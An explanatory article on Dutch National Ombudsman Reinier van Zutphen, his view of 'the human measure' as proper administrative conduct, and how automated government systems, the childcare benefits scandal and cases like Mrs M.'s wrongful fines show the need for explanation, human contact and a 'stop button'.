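# Reinier van Zutphen on "the human measure" and automated government

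## The Dutch National Ombudsman and the meaning of "the human measure"

Reinier van Zutphen is the National Ombudsman of the Netherlands, the official people can turn to when a public authority has treated them badly. He took office on 1 April 2015 and leaves on 1 April 2027. Dutch politicians and civil servants often call for "de menselijke maat" (the human measure), meaning government that takes account of the person affected. Van Zutphen wants that too, but he is a little impatient with the phrase. To him it describes ordinary good work, which he thinks officials too often fail to do when they rely on rules and computer systems.

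### From judge to ombudsman

Van Zutphen was born in Wageningen in 1960 and spent most of his earlier career as a judge. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Dutch parliament appoints Van Zutphen as National Ombudsman*, he served in five Dutch cities, in Luxembourg and on Curaçao. He led the Netherlands Association for the Judiciary from 2007 to 2012 and was then president of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal. The House of Representatives appointed him ombudsman for six years on 3 February 2015, and he took the oath on 31 March, according to its *National Ombudsman Reinier van Zutphen officially sworn in* (2015). His second term began on 1 April 2021.

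In a letter of 15 June 2026 to the Speaker of the House, Van Zutphen (2026) asked to be reappointed for a third term and wrote that there was still a world to win for citizens and government. Eighteen days later, news came that he would step down. The European Network of Ombudsmen's *Reinier van Zutphen to step down after second term as National Ombudsman* (2026) carried his statement that he could easily have continued for several more years, but that the end of a second term made sense as a time to look for a successor. It is unclear what happened between the two dates. The House took applications for the post until 22 October.

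### What the ombudsman can and cannot do

The Dutch office follows a Swedish model. In 1809 the Swedish parliament created an ombudsman to check whether civil servants kept to the law, and that ombudsman reported to parliament, not the king. The Dutch ombudsman, created in 1982, also reports to parliament. Van Zutphen explained this in October 2023, when he testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services. "You are my boss," he told the members, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), the House's transcript of the hearing. The ombudsman swears his oath before the Speaker of the House because the House appoints him to check how authorities carry out its laws.

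Anyone who deals with a Dutch authority may complain, including a pensioner in Canada or a visa applicant in New Zealand. Complaints go first to the agency concerned, so it can put things right, and people who are still dissatisfied can then go to the ombudsman. He may see all documents except state secrets, enter any premises and hear people under oath, though he told the inquiry that he hardly ever uses the last power because everyone cooperates. He can also start investigations on his own initiative into problems that cause many complaints.

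Unlike a judge, he cannot order an authority to do anything, and he does not rule on decisions that people can take to court. He told the inquiry that he was usually dissatisfied with the results because ministers and members of parliament accept his conclusions and then ignore his recommendations. His remit covers only public bodies, which matters more as they hand tasks to private firms. The Interior Ministry is studying whether to widen his remit, and in June 2025 the minister told the House that there seemed to be grounds for doing so.

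The office received 23,001 requests in 2025, according to the annual report that the Nationale ombudsman (2026) presented to the House in May. Of these, 16,896 were complaints and signals, and the rest were questions and other contacts. Staff dealt with 22,780 requests that year, very few of which ended in a judgment on an authority's conduct. In 19,726 (87%), staff listened, gave information or pointed the person to the right organisation. In another 1,063, they intervened by asking the agency whether a solution was possible. The ombudsman passed judgment 524 times, in 483 letters and 41 reports. Van Zutphen also opened seven investigations on his own initiative and finished none.

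Van Zutphen (2026) corrected some of these figures in *Brief van de Nationale ombudsman*, apologising to the House on 4 June because his staff had counted some requests twice. The annual report had wrongly shown a rise in requests about the Tax Administration, which had fallen from 1,099 to 868. The English summary, the National Ombudsman's *Do what is necessary*, has the same mistake. Requests about the Benefits Service, which pays childcare benefit among other things, numbered 208, not 113. He gave no new overall total, so 23,001 is best read as approximate. The annual report also has two different totals for 2024, 24,962 and 24,269, so the fall in requests since then is between about 5% and 8%. The figure of 25,000 in his office's publicity includes the work of the ombudsmen for children and for veterans.

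### Propriety, and how it differs from legality

Under article 9:27 of the General Administrative Law Act, the ombudsman judges whether an authority has behaved "behoorlijk", or properly. Courts review whether a decision was lawful, but this standard, *behoorlijkheid* (propriety), also requires officials to treat people decently throughout the process. Officials can therefore follow every rule and still fail to meet it. Van Zutphen told the Tweede Kamer that most people who contact him feel badly treated, more than they dispute an outcome. They asked for information and did not get it, or wanted an explanation and nobody replied.

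One case from the annual report shows the difference. Waternet, which collects taxes for a water board around Amsterdam, had trouble with a new computer system and sent out no tax assessments for years. Once it had fixed the problem, residents received several assessments at once, and many got into financial difficulty. The ombudsman advised the water board to apologise, talk to people, give clear information and look for a solution with them, advice that applies whether or not the residents owed the tax.

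Propriety includes obeying the law, but it also requires much more. In another 2025 case, about inspectors who visited someone's home to check the population register, the ombudsman found a gross violation of the fundamental right to the inviolability of the home.

The ombudsman sets out what he expects in the *Behoorlijkheidswijzer* (Propriety Guide). His office spent several years revising it with academics, complaints handlers and government professionals, and launched the new version in January 2026. It has four core values:

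- good contact with citizens
- do what is necessary
- work for all citizens
- act fairly

Few officials would oppose any of these, and the office presents them mainly as a way to start a conversation. Complaints handlers assess cases against the more detailed requirements beneath them, using a checklist to pick the relevant ones. Van Zutphen ranks good contact above the other values. In the statement published as the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Ombudsman* (2026), he called it the foundation and said that any promise to restore trust is empty without it.

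### "Nothing other than" doing your work properly

Van Zutphen gave his clearest definition of the human measure in an April 2024 interview with the magazine of UWV, the agency that runs unemployment and disability insurance for employees. UWV's strategy included giving staff more room to apply the human measure, and the interviewer assumed he would be all for it. He answered, by his own account a little mockingly, that this was wonderful, but that the human measure is nothing other than doing your work properly and taking your conduct towards clients seriously (Wiegant, 2024, *Menselijke maat is niets anders dan je werk behoorlijk doen*). He said officials should treat people honestly, dare to look them in the eye when they make a decision, and be able to explain why they are making it.

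He used the word *behoorlijk* for "properly", the same word as in the legal test. So he defined a loose political phrase using a standard his office has applied to complaints for decades. This makes the human measure less grand than it sounds and easier to check.

**Treating people honestly.** The Dutch word here is *eerlijk*, which means both "honest" and "fair", and Van Zutphen seems to intend both. In the annual report, he and his fellow ombudsmen ask government to tell "the honest story", including what is not possible and where residents have no say. They criticise the Ministry of Defence for leaving injured veterans in compensation procedures for years without telling them where they stand. Government can refuse a request and still meet this standard, provided it does so clearly and promptly instead of leaving people with a vague "maybe" for years.

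**Daring to look them in the eye.** The annual report opens with a case that closely fits this phrase, although the ombudsmen do not use it there. Residents of Albergen, a village in the municipality of Tubbergen, complained about how the municipality had acted and communicated over a planned centre for asylum seekers. They faced four lawyers and never spoke to anyone from the municipality itself. The ombudsman ruled that the municipality had handled the complaints improperly because it had outsourced contact with its own citizens and so had in effect broken it off.

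In *Majoor Bosshardt rede*, a lecture for the Salvation Army, Van Zutphen (2026) guessed at why this would take daring. Officials may avoid the conversation out of embarrassment, because they have no solution to offer or could find one only with great effort. If he is right, these officials are not necessarily indifferent, and telling them to care more will not help much.

**Being able to explain why** is the part of the definition that matters most once computers enter the process. It applies to the decision as well as to the letter that announces it. Officials can only explain a decision if they know the reasons for it, and "the system came up with this" is not a reason that a person can weigh or dispute.

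Van Zutphen therefore finds it odd to offer the human measure as a special programme, since it "should always be there", as he told Wiegant. An agency that announces it as something new is either admitting that its normal service lacks it or treating decency as an extra. He also distinguishes it from individual exceptions (*maatwerk*), a term he thinks people have misused to patch up bad policy.

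UWV's approach has some merit. Staff with long waiting lists and strict instructions may need their managers to tell them explicitly that they can take time for a conversation, and a strategy document is one way to do that. Van Zutphen partly concedes this. In the same interview, he praised UWV's board for refusing to carry out measures it considers inhumane. He said the next task, which sounds rather like a programme, was to get line managers and front-line staff to think and act the same way.

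### How he came to the phrase, and what he says now

Others used the phrase "the human measure" before Van Zutphen did. In an early interview with the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the interviewer asked him about a claim by Jaap Uijlenbroek, a senior civil servant, that digitalisation and "system thinking" had made government lose sight of the human measure. Van Zutphen agreed and called the point almost too obvious to make, but added that apparently somebody had to keep making it because government would not act on it unprompted. The interview is undated but probably from late 2015 or early 2016, because he had recently got to know the ministries' legal directors and had just opened an investigation into the Tax Administration's campaign to replace its blue paper envelopes with digital messages.

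In that interview, he said that systems are fine but there must be room for an alternative. He gave the example of people whose finances are under a court-appointed administrator and who may not have a bank card. The administrator gives them cash for a new passport, but the town hall accepts only cards. He also complained about departments that write to ask whether someone is all right, hear nothing back and conclude that all is well, when he thought the silence was a reason to go and check.

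In recent years he has tended to use other phrases. One that appears in his office's annual reports is "the citizen's perspective". The report for 2024 was titled *Put the citizen at the centre*, and the one for 2025 *Do what is necessary*. When he presented the report for 2025 on 21 May 2026, he said that the second motto follows from the first, because whoever puts citizens at the centre knows what they need. He did not use the words "menselijke maat" in that speech, which appears in full in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbieding jaarverslag Nationale ombudsman*, or in the Salvation Army lecture two and a half weeks later.

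He has not explained the change, and it may only be a matter of taste, but the two phrases differ in scope. The human measure, as he defined it in 2024, is about how an official behaves towards a person when making a decision. "Do what is necessary" also covers preventing problems. In the May speech he compared it to flooding, saying that when a dike breaks you put sandbags at the door, but it is much better to have acted before anyone needs them. That includes dealing with the laws and causes behind a problem, which no front-line official can fix by being decent. He also said that government has to restore trust, and named as one reason the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

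### Where algorithms come in

All of this assumes that an official decides, but often a computer does much of the deciding, using an algorithm, a set of steps for getting from data to an outcome. The simplest kind is a fixed decision tree that people write in advance, such as a rule that grants the benefit if the applicant's income is below a certain amount and she lives alone. In machine learning, the computer derives patterns from large numbers of past cases and applies them to new ones, and even the people who built the system may find it hard to explain a particular outcome.

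Automated decision-making means that algorithms make decisions from data without human intervention, so no one has to look the applicant in the eye. Van Zutphen did not mention automation in his definition, but he ended the UWV interview by warning the agency not to let anyone fool it about what automation can do. With a decision tree, an official can look up which rule led to a refusal and explain it, provided that someone has kept the rules readable and the applicant can reach that official. With machine learning, there may be no such rule to look up.

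## How automated and rule-driven systems fail people

Much of Van Zutphen's criticism starts from the problem that an official may be able to look up the rule behind a decision and still have the wrong facts about the person. He has made this criticism across many reports and one long session under oath, but it forms a single argument. Government systems work from records, and a record can be wrong, or can be correct but leave out what matters about someone's life. The outcome is then wrong even if the system works as designed. The person affected cannot see the cause, and each official she reaches sees only part of it and has no duty to fix the rest. She gets stuck and trusts government less.

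*Een burger is geen dataset* ("A citizen is not a dataset"), the Nationale ombudsman's 2021 vision of how government should use data and algorithms, accepts that computers can make large processes faster and more accurate. But when agencies link their systems, one wrong entry can reach several of them and cause the same mistake every month.

The annual report for 2017 (Nationale ombudsman, 2018) describes a woman who lost her housing benefit because the population register listed her at the wrong house number. She had lived in the home since 2013, but the municipality could not correct the register retroactively. The Tax Administration, which had stopped the benefit, paid it from 2013 only after the ombudsman stepped in.

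In the other case, correcting the record would not have helped, because it was already accurate. Sara (not her real name) had fled a violent husband with her two children and was living in a women's shelter. She was still married, so the benefit rules automatically made her husband her "benefit partner", and his income disqualified her. She could avoid this by proving that she was in a shelter, but she was in no state to deal with forms.

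### Lost in a digital maze

The ombudsman's report 2017/114, *Verdwaald in een digitaal doolhof* ("Lost in a digital maze"), is about a woman who kept receiving traffic fines and vehicle tax bills for cars she did not own. The case involved the agencies that keep the vehicle register (the RDW), collect vehicle tax (the Tax Administration) and collect fines (the CJIB). The 2021 vision retells the case, and *Uitwerking casus Nationale ombudsman voor docenten* (2022), a teaching note from the Dutch civic education organisation ProDemos, adds details and calls the woman Mrs M.

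Mrs M.'s case began when someone registered several cars using a forged extract from the population register. When fines and taxes fell due, the agencies could not trace the owner because the details were false. Each agency then searched for the owner separately, using an algorithm that, if it could not find the owner, looked for another match on name and date of birth. Mrs M. had the same surname and date of birth as the false owner, so her name came up every time.

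The match was weaker evidence than it looked because her date of birth was fictitious. When someone comes to the Netherlands and their date of birth is unknown, the authorities record it as 1 January or 1 July of their birth year. Two people born in the same year normally have about a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, but if both have fictitious dates, the chance is closer to 1 in 2. A search that gives every date of birth equal weight will therefore pick out the wrong person more often among immigrants, even if nobody intends it.

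After Mrs M. complained, the agencies seemed to correct the mistake, but then more fines arrived. Several times, staff checked by hand and did not issue a fine, and they told her they could only cancel what she owed. That left the cars in her name, and the search still led to her, so the next offence or tax bill started the process again. The manual checks may have helped to hide the fault, since each one closed a file without anyone having to ask why the same woman's name kept coming up.

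Each agency looked only for a mistake in its own system. According to the Nationale ombudsman, it took a long time to become clear that the system worked as intended and that the data were wrong. This explanation is only partly convincing, because bad data started the problem but a poor design choice caused it to affect Mrs M. The search was designed to return the next best match when it could not find the right one, though it could have returned no match instead. ProDemos notes that the ombudsman himself found it careless to write to someone because two details matched.

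Once the ombudsman brought the three agencies together, they found a lasting solution. The RDW removed the cars from Mrs M.'s name. Without a registered owner, the cars could not legally be on the road, and the CJIB arranged an alert that lets the police stop and identify the driver. The RDW also warned the parking service, in case it was still using an outdated copy of the register. The RDW then sent Mrs M. flowers and a gift voucher.

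The ombudsman upheld her complaint. He welcomed the solution but said it had taken far too long, and the agencies had given her no easy way to raise her problem with all of them together. The government says the original fraud is no longer possible, because since 2014 anyone registering a vehicle has had to give a citizen service number. That should stop people from registering cars with a forged extract, but it does not make anyone responsible for errors that involve several agencies.

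Mrs M. was not the only one. Alkaya, van Dijk and Knops's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020), a set of parliamentary questions with a minister's answers, concerns a woman whose car was stolen in 1998. The CJIB and the Tax Administration pursued her with fines and bailiffs for years afterwards. Two members of parliament asked about her in June 2018, and the minister answered in January 2020.

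People in this position may well lose trust in government, though these cases do not measure that. The 2021 vision quotes citizens who seem fairly relaxed about data in general. One gave the government a seven out of ten and wanted more explanation before making it an eight. Another disliked it when the Tax Administration began filling in tax returns in advance, but later got used to it. Distrust seems more likely to come from being wronged and then ignored than from the use of data itself.

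### The childcare benefits scandal

The largest Dutch example is the childcare benefits scandal. In his sworn testimony to the parliamentary inquiry, Van Zutphen pointed mostly to causes other than algorithms, although people often cite the scandal as a warning about them. The 2021 vision also cites it this way, as proof that government use of data can go terribly wrong.

One of Van Zutphen's predecessors, Brenninkmeijer, had warned in 2010 about what happens to parents when their benefit suddenly stops. In August 2017 Van Zutphen published his own report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), on 232 families who used the same childminding agency. He told the inquiry that a later committee put the number at 302. The Benefits Service, then part of the Tax Administration, was investigating the agency for possible abuse, and in 2014 it stopped the parents' benefit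 overnight.

One of the parents was "Cari", who had a one-year-old daughter. The service told her to prove she was entitled to the benefit. She sent in a large pile of documents, but the service told her that some were missing. She phoned repeatedly and never found out which ones. The service would not let her apply again and rejected her request for a review. According to the Nationale ombudsman, many parents had to take their children out of childcare because they could no longer afford it, and some gave up a job, a course or a back-to-work programme. The ombudsman agreed that government must fight abuse but called this approach too harsh. The Tax Administration admitted this and promised to change how it worked.

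Van Zutphen described to the inquiry how the rules made things worse. If a family had received €100,000 and could account for only €80,000, the service reclaimed the full €100,000, where one might expect it to reclaim €20,000, perhaps with a fine. It did this even though the official handling the file could see that €80,000 had gone on childcare. The family no longer had the money, and the childminder, who had done the work, was not going to give it back.

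A label in a parent's file could then make the debt almost impossible to escape. People who could not pay normally had two years to settle under a payment arrangement, after which the government stopped collecting the rest. Parents whom the service had marked for "intent or gross negligence" could get neither this arrangement nor debt relief. Both terms come from criminal law, where a prosecutor has to prove them. Van Zutphen said that officials had applied them without such proof, sometimes to people who had ticked the wrong box.

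He traced all this to what he called "fraud thinking". In his account, the government labelled people "fraudsters" if they made a mistake, misunderstood a form or were a day late. In the case of the 232 families, it also judged parents by the agency they used. He summed up the finding of his 2017 report as "You were already convicted before the trial had started", according to the Tweede Kamer's transcript.

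He also said that the letters to the parents "were not automated decisions", so somebody had made each decision deliberately. He concluded that the organisation did not care what happened to the families. When a member of the inquiry pressed him, he conceded that nobody had ever told him so and that he inferred it from letters that put people deep in debt overnight. His interviews also suggest another explanation. Some staff found the approach very hard, but believed that the law was the law and that they were doing the right thing.

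### What the algorithm added

Data and algorithms played a part in the wider scandal. In April 2017 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip that the Benefits Service might be processing the dual nationality of people who applied for childcare benefit. It investigated and reported in July 2020. According to the trade publication Nextens, the authority found that the service had for years processed these data in a way that was unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper. The government accepted these conclusions, as the state secretary repeated in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

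The service also used a risk-scoring model to rank applications so that officials could check those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit at the time of the investigation, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, so the method of choosing whom to check could affect many people.

The model influenced whom officials checked, while the rules determined what happened to people once officials found something wrong. Even if the model had been perfectly fair, the rules would still have ruined families over small mistakes, though the mix of backgrounds among those families would have been different. Under milder rules, a biased model would still have been discriminatory, but being selected would have harmed a family far less.

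Discrimination did not depend on the model alone. The fraud investigation into the childminding agency shows that officials could single out a group of families without giving each one a risk score. Days before Van Zutphen testified, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found indirect but not direct discrimination in three cases. As he understood the rulings, parents with a Turkish, Moroccan or Antillean background had been more likely to suffer from the service's approach.

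The scandal is therefore weak evidence against automated decisions in themselves, but much better evidence against harsh rules, suspicion of whole groups, and using nationality to decide whom to check. Van Zutphen made a more modest claim about automation at the inquiry, where he named automated decision-making as one reason government had become more businesslike over the years. When a member objected that this need not mean poorer service, Van Zutphen agreed but said that it did affect contact, which had become less frequent and less substantial.

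Another example from his testimony makes a stronger case for keeping people involved. The Netherlands used to lock up about 30,000 people a year for not paying certain fines, and they still owed the money when they came out. The number has since fallen to a few hundred. Van Zutphen credits the drop to police officers in Rotterdam who refused to pick people up and judges in Amsterdam who turned down the prosecutors' requests. They didn't need anyone to redesign the system first, but they could not have refused if a computer had carried out every step.

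But many people at the Benefits Service could have objected, and most of them went along. One who did object, a civil servant named Niessen, raised the alarm 55 times, according to the chair of the inquiry. Van Zutphen replied that someone who does this alone is on an almost impassable road. A person in the process is a safeguard only if they have the authority to stop it and colleagues who will back them up.

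### People who cannot get in

Some people cannot use a system at all, so they have trouble before it makes any decision about them. Van Zutphen complained about this early in his first term, citing town halls that accepted only bank cards as payment for passports. He told the inquiry in 2023 that the most common complaint was still that government did not answer, but that complaints about digital services had been growing.

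He described a woman who wanted to apply for social assistance. The municipality sent her to its website, which she needed help to use. The form required an email address, so her helper made one up. She had no computer at home, so she missed the municipality's emailed summons to an appointment, and it penalised her for not turning up. Its records would have shown a valid address and an applicant who ignored her messages.

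Younger people can miss digital messages from the government too. "Koen", who was 35, had activated his account with MijnOverheid, the government's online portal, years earlier, but he still received letters on paper and hardly ever looked at the portal's message box. The RDW sent the reminder about his car's roadworthiness test there, and he only found out when he was told to pay a fine. When the ombudsman and a broadcaster invited complaints about the message box, they received 552. *Hoezo MijnOverheid*, the Nationale ombudsman's report that followed in 2017, warned that people who cannot deal with government digitally risk losing access to public services.

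In a letter to the politicians forming a new cabinet, the Nationale ombudsman (2017) wrote that digital services are a godsend for some people, while others cannot arrange their affairs digitally. He asked government not to force everyone online and to always make personal contact possible. Things have improved somewhat since, but more than five years later the Nationale ombudsman's *DigiD helpt niet mee* ("DigiD doesn't help") reported that the office was still receiving regular complaints about access.

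The emergency fund for energy bills is a recent example. When it opened for the third time in 2025, only people who had a DigiD, the Dutch digital identity, and the means to use it could apply. The Nationale ombudsman objected that this excluded people in advance who needed help just as much as others. A paper form would have solved that problem, but some people also missed out because the money ran out. The fund's budget depended on how many energy companies were willing to contribute, not on how many households were in trouble.

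### When the computer is not the problem

A computer fault at Waternet delayed tax bills, and residents then received several years' bills at once. Waternet had already repaired the fault by the time people turned to the ombudsman, which they did mainly because they felt that nobody was listening to them. According to the Nationale ombudsman, residents reported better help once the water board began to follow his advice. Better software might have prevented the backlog, but residents also needed answers about how to pay, which software could not have given them.

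Residents of Tubbergen ended up in much the same position as Mrs M., although no computer was involved. They could not reach anyone who was responsible for the problem and able to talk to them about it. The municipality was nearby and had officials who knew what it had decided and why, but it chose to send four lawyers instead.

The ombudsman sees other municipalities avoiding such conversations too, as tensions over asylum centres rise. A council may have good reasons to involve lawyers when a dispute could end up in court, but it can also send an alderman. After the ombudsman's report, Tubbergen's mayor and aldermen said they wanted to restore trust by listening better, being open and working with residents on solutions.

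## Explanation, human contact and a stop button

Mrs M. and the residents of Tubbergen needed an official who could explain what had happened and do something about it. The ombudsman's office calls this meaningful human contact and asks for it in *Een burger is geen dataset*, the vision it published on 2 March 2021. The office supported other bodies' legal and ethical guidelines for algorithms, but found that they did not always mention the citizen's perspective. Computable reported that Van Zutphen planned to use the vision as a standard for judging complaints.

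### Three demands

The vision asks agencies to be clear, accessible and solution-oriented.

Before an agency can be clear with citizens, it has to work out which data an algorithm uses, what it is for, and how its results affect people. The agency must keep track of this even if a private company supplied the software, and it must record who is responsible for what. Its officials can then explain an outcome to anyone who asks. Citizens should be able to see how a decision was made, which data went into it, and who can correct a mistake. Police and intelligence services may have good reasons for secrecy, but the ombudsman still expects them to think about the effects on citizens.

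An accessible agency finds out who its users are and what they can manage, and lets them get in touch in a way that suits them. It also has to act with other agencies as "one government". If a problem involves several agencies, they should sort out the corrections among themselves, so that the citizen gets a solution without having to find out who caused it.

To be solution-oriented, an agency must decide in advance what its system can handle, when not to use it, and what to do for people whose situations do not fit it. Citizens must always be able to reach a person and get an individual exception. The algorithm should support officials, not replace them. Officials need to be free to depart from its output, and their managers and colleagues need to make them feel that they can.

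Taken literally, that would rule out fully automated decisions, but a footnote in the vision suggests a softer rule, that human intervention becomes more important as the impact on citizens grows. A computer could then grant a routine request alone, while a person would have to look at a decision to stop someone's income. The ombudsman sets no threshold, so agencies have to judge what counts as a large impact.

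### The stop button

The vision's most concrete proposal is a "stop button" (*stopknop*), which can be any way to step in when an automated process goes wrong. Both citizens and officials must be able to use it, and a person then judges the case outside the system. The agency must ensure there is always a solution and that everyone knows who has to provide it. The system should also flag its own anomalies as early as possible, so that an official can act before anyone complains.

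The Nationale ombudsman found that the agencies had fallen short on all three demands when they handled Mrs M.'s fines. With a stop button, she could have raised the alarm herself, or an official could have stepped in, perhaps because the system had flagged the false details.

But a stop button at one agency would probably not have been enough. The manual checks had already removed individual fines from the system without preventing the next one. Whoever pressed the button would also have needed to find out why the system kept selecting her and to get the other two agencies to act.

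The vision is also unclear about how much power the button gives a citizen. In one passage, citizens can intervene in the system. In another, they can use the button to tell the government that something is wrong. If the button only sends a message, Mrs M. still has to pay while she waits for an answer. If it suspends the process, people could also use it to delay paying fines they owe. The ombudsman does not say whether collection should stop while an official looks at the case.

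### What the vision rests on

The ombudsman's office hired a research firm to interview thirty citizens in depth about what mattered to them when government uses data and algorithms. One interviewee said that disagreeing with a machine feels like the end of the matter, whereas you can still argue with a person. Interviews like these are a good way to find out what worries people, but they cannot show how many people share a worry or whether talking to an official leads to better outcomes.

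Staff also spoke to four agencies: UWV, the police, the Tax Administration and the SVB, which pays child benefit and state pensions. The agencies said they mainly used algorithms to support their staff and handle routine cases. For example, a computer could check whether someone qualified for more time to pay and, if so, grant it immediately. Otherwise, an official looked at the request.

No examples of algorithms directly harming anyone came up in these conversations, but that is weak evidence that none did. The agencies were describing their own practice, and one was the Tax Administration, which ran the Benefits Service during the childcare benefits scandal. Agencies may also overlook harm from an algorithm that only chooses whom to check, because an official makes the decision afterwards.

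None of the four gave citizens a direct role in developing algorithms. Some thought that citizens would need technical knowledge to contribute, or that algorithms used only to support services did not really affect citizens. Most were open to involving them more. Even without knowing how the search worked, Mrs M. could have told the designers something useful about what happens when it returns the wrong person.

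### What the Council of State had already advised

The Raad van State (2018), or Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had already raised some of these ideas in unsolicited advice on how digital government affects citizens. It spoke to the ombudsman's office while preparing the advice, so the two sources are not fully independent, but the Council was more precise about the law.

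The Council thought that existing principles of good administration could provide the necessary direction if agencies interpreted them more strictly. A decision should explain in lay terms whether the agency used automated decision rules, which ones it used, and which data came from other agencies. That information might have led Mrs M. to the vehicle register much sooner. The Council did propose one new principle, a right of access to government and meaningful contact with it.

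The ombudsman wants people to be able to leave an automated process whenever it goes wrong. The Council focused on the objection stage, when a citizen asks an agency to reconsider its decision, and advised that a person should then look at the case afresh. It gave this advice because some agencies make hundreds of thousands or even millions of decisions a month, and it doubted that they could consider an individual exception in every one.

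The Council acknowledged the drawback that the people who most need help may be the least able to object. It therefore recommended that agencies investigate whether an objection points to a wider problem. In one of its examples, from 2013, speed cameras misclassified campers and cars with bicycle racks as cars with trailers, which have a lower speed limit. When the mistake came to light, the minister saw no way for the government to correct the fines on its own initiative, so drivers had to appeal.

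The Raad van State also tried to define which decisions computers should not take alone. It suggested decisions that really affect someone's bodily integrity, privacy or family life, and irreversible ones with severe financial consequences. It rejected "major consequences for citizens", a test close to the ombudsman's impact rule, as too subjective. The Council's criteria would be easier to apply, but they could miss harm that builds up. Mrs M. kept getting traffic fines, and no single fine would have met the criteria.

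### The government's first reply

State Secretary Knops endorsed all three of the ombudsman's demands in his reply of 11 May 2021, the Interior Ministry letter *Rapport De burger is geen dataset* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021). He said he was funding work on public registers of algorithms, but admitted that a register would not mean much to people who do not know what an algorithm is. The letter perhaps comes closest to offering what Mrs M. had needed with the government's newly opened contact point for mistakes in its records, which would help people correct wrong data and repair the consequences.

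Knops was more cautious about the stop button. Services for people with complex problems already had one, but it was for municipalities, not citizens. A municipality could press it when cooperation between authorities got stuck, and the parties would then look for a solution together. Knops agreed with the principle, but said only that this experience would help the ministry consider whether and how to use the method for automated decisions.

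On the same day, Van Zutphen presented his annual report to the House. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanbieding van het jaarverslag van de Nationale ombudsman over het jaar 2020* (2021), he warned that government would get stuck if it tried to use the same systems to solve the problems they had caused. He wanted different systems that gave both staff and citizens more room to do the right thing.

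### Where Dutch law stands

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already bans decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Dutch law makes a broad exception for decisions that are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task. The exception does not cover profiling, which means using personal data to assess people or predict their behaviour. An agency can therefore let a computer apply a fixed income limit, but it needs a specific law before a computer can refuse someone because of a risk profile.

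The General Administrative Law Act also requires agencies to give sound reasons for their decisions, but it does not mention algorithms. The government's discussion paper *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht* explains that courts have filled in some of the detail. In 2017 the country's highest administrative court ruled on AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen deposits for permits. It held that the authorities must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations on their own initiative, so that people can challenge them. A year later the court narrowed this duty to case-specific data, with standard data available on request. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting possible fraud, partly because people could not see or check how it worked.

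The government published the discussion paper in 2024 to ask whether the Act needed specific rules on algorithms. It received sixteen responses, which the state secretary summarised in the Ministerie van BZK's *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025). Many respondents wanted more openness about the role of algorithms in individual decisions. A group of academics proposed requiring agencies to explain, in understandable language, which data and decision rules they had used. Municipalities asked for clear limits because they did not want agencies and judges to have to fill in open norms.

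The cabinet agreed that more was needed and decided to study changes to the Act. It was still studying them in June 2026, when the Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) promised the House an update in October. The cabinet had reason to be careful, because a badly written duty could produce long letters that nobody reads. The state secretary had suggested putting a short explanation in the decision and more detail online.

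People may not know that there is an algorithm to ask about. The SVB told the government that it used algorithms to determine what people were entitled to and listed them in a public register, but did not mention them explicitly in its letters. The EU's AI Act will not completely fill this gap. The *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht* noted that the draft Act would not cover relatively simple rule-based systems, the kind Dutch authorities mainly used.

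### Does a human reviewer make a difference?

A common objection to human review is that officials may simply approve whatever the computer suggests. Agencies have some legal reason to settle for this, because the GDPR's ban applies only to decisions that are *solely* automated. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

In October 2024 the data protection authority advised the government on risk selection, in which an algorithm picks files for officials to check. The government's lawyer had thought this could well count as automated decision-making. The authority concluded that it does not, provided any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. It also said that agencies must check for discrimination beforehand and keep checking. Selection must have no other significant effects on people, it said, and if a decision follows,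 they must be able to find out about the selection.

*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) examined how agencies dealt with these conditions. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 86 public agencies, received 36 complete replies and held group interviews with eleven agencies. Almost all said that human intervention was a given. But one interviewee pointed out that it can be no more than an official's initials, in which case the computer still decides. Another said that staff got no explanation of what the system had done, and that their agency did not yet quite meet the authority's standard.

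The Ministerie van BZK read these findings rather generously when it told the House that, in the practice studied, meaningful human intervention always took place between selection and decision. The researchers had relied on what agencies told them and had not examined how the tools worked in practice. The ministry did warn that the findings might not apply to other agencies.

Some agencies had thought about how to keep officials independent. One added randomly chosen files to those its system had selected, because staff who see only offenders may start to believe that most people break the rules. Others deliberately did not tell staff why the system had selected a file. This may make the assessment fairer, but it prevents the official from explaining the selection to the person concerned, which the ombudsman wants officials to do. An agency could solve this by having one official assess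 the file and another explain the selection afterwards.

The objection is weaker against the kind of contact the ombudsman has in mind. A reviewer who sees only the record the computer used has little reason to reach a different answer. Someone who talks to the citizen may learn what is missing from the record, such as that Mrs M. never owned the cars. Even so, the people she reached told her they could do nothing more.

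### What happens to his recommendations

Van Zutphen told the parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that politicians usually accept his conclusions and ignore his recommendations. The cabinet's reply to the 2024 annual reports, *Reactie op de jaarverslagen 2024 van de Nationale ombudsman en de Kinderombudsman* (Rijkaart, 2025), suggests a more mixed picture, although it is the government's own account. In it, Rijkaart, the interior minister, described several changes that had followed from the ombudsman's work, including a programme to help officials acknowledge and repair harm to citizens. Ministers had also told the police and the military police to consider more explicitly what a terrorism alert could do to someone's life.

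Sometimes the government openly disagreed. It again refused to apologise to people with Q fever, saying it had acted on the knowledge available during the epidemic. It also defended requiring a DigiD for the emergency energy fund, because the fund needed applicants' income data, but it paid for extra help for people who struggled to apply. Van Zutphen may not like these answers, but they at least make the government's position clear.

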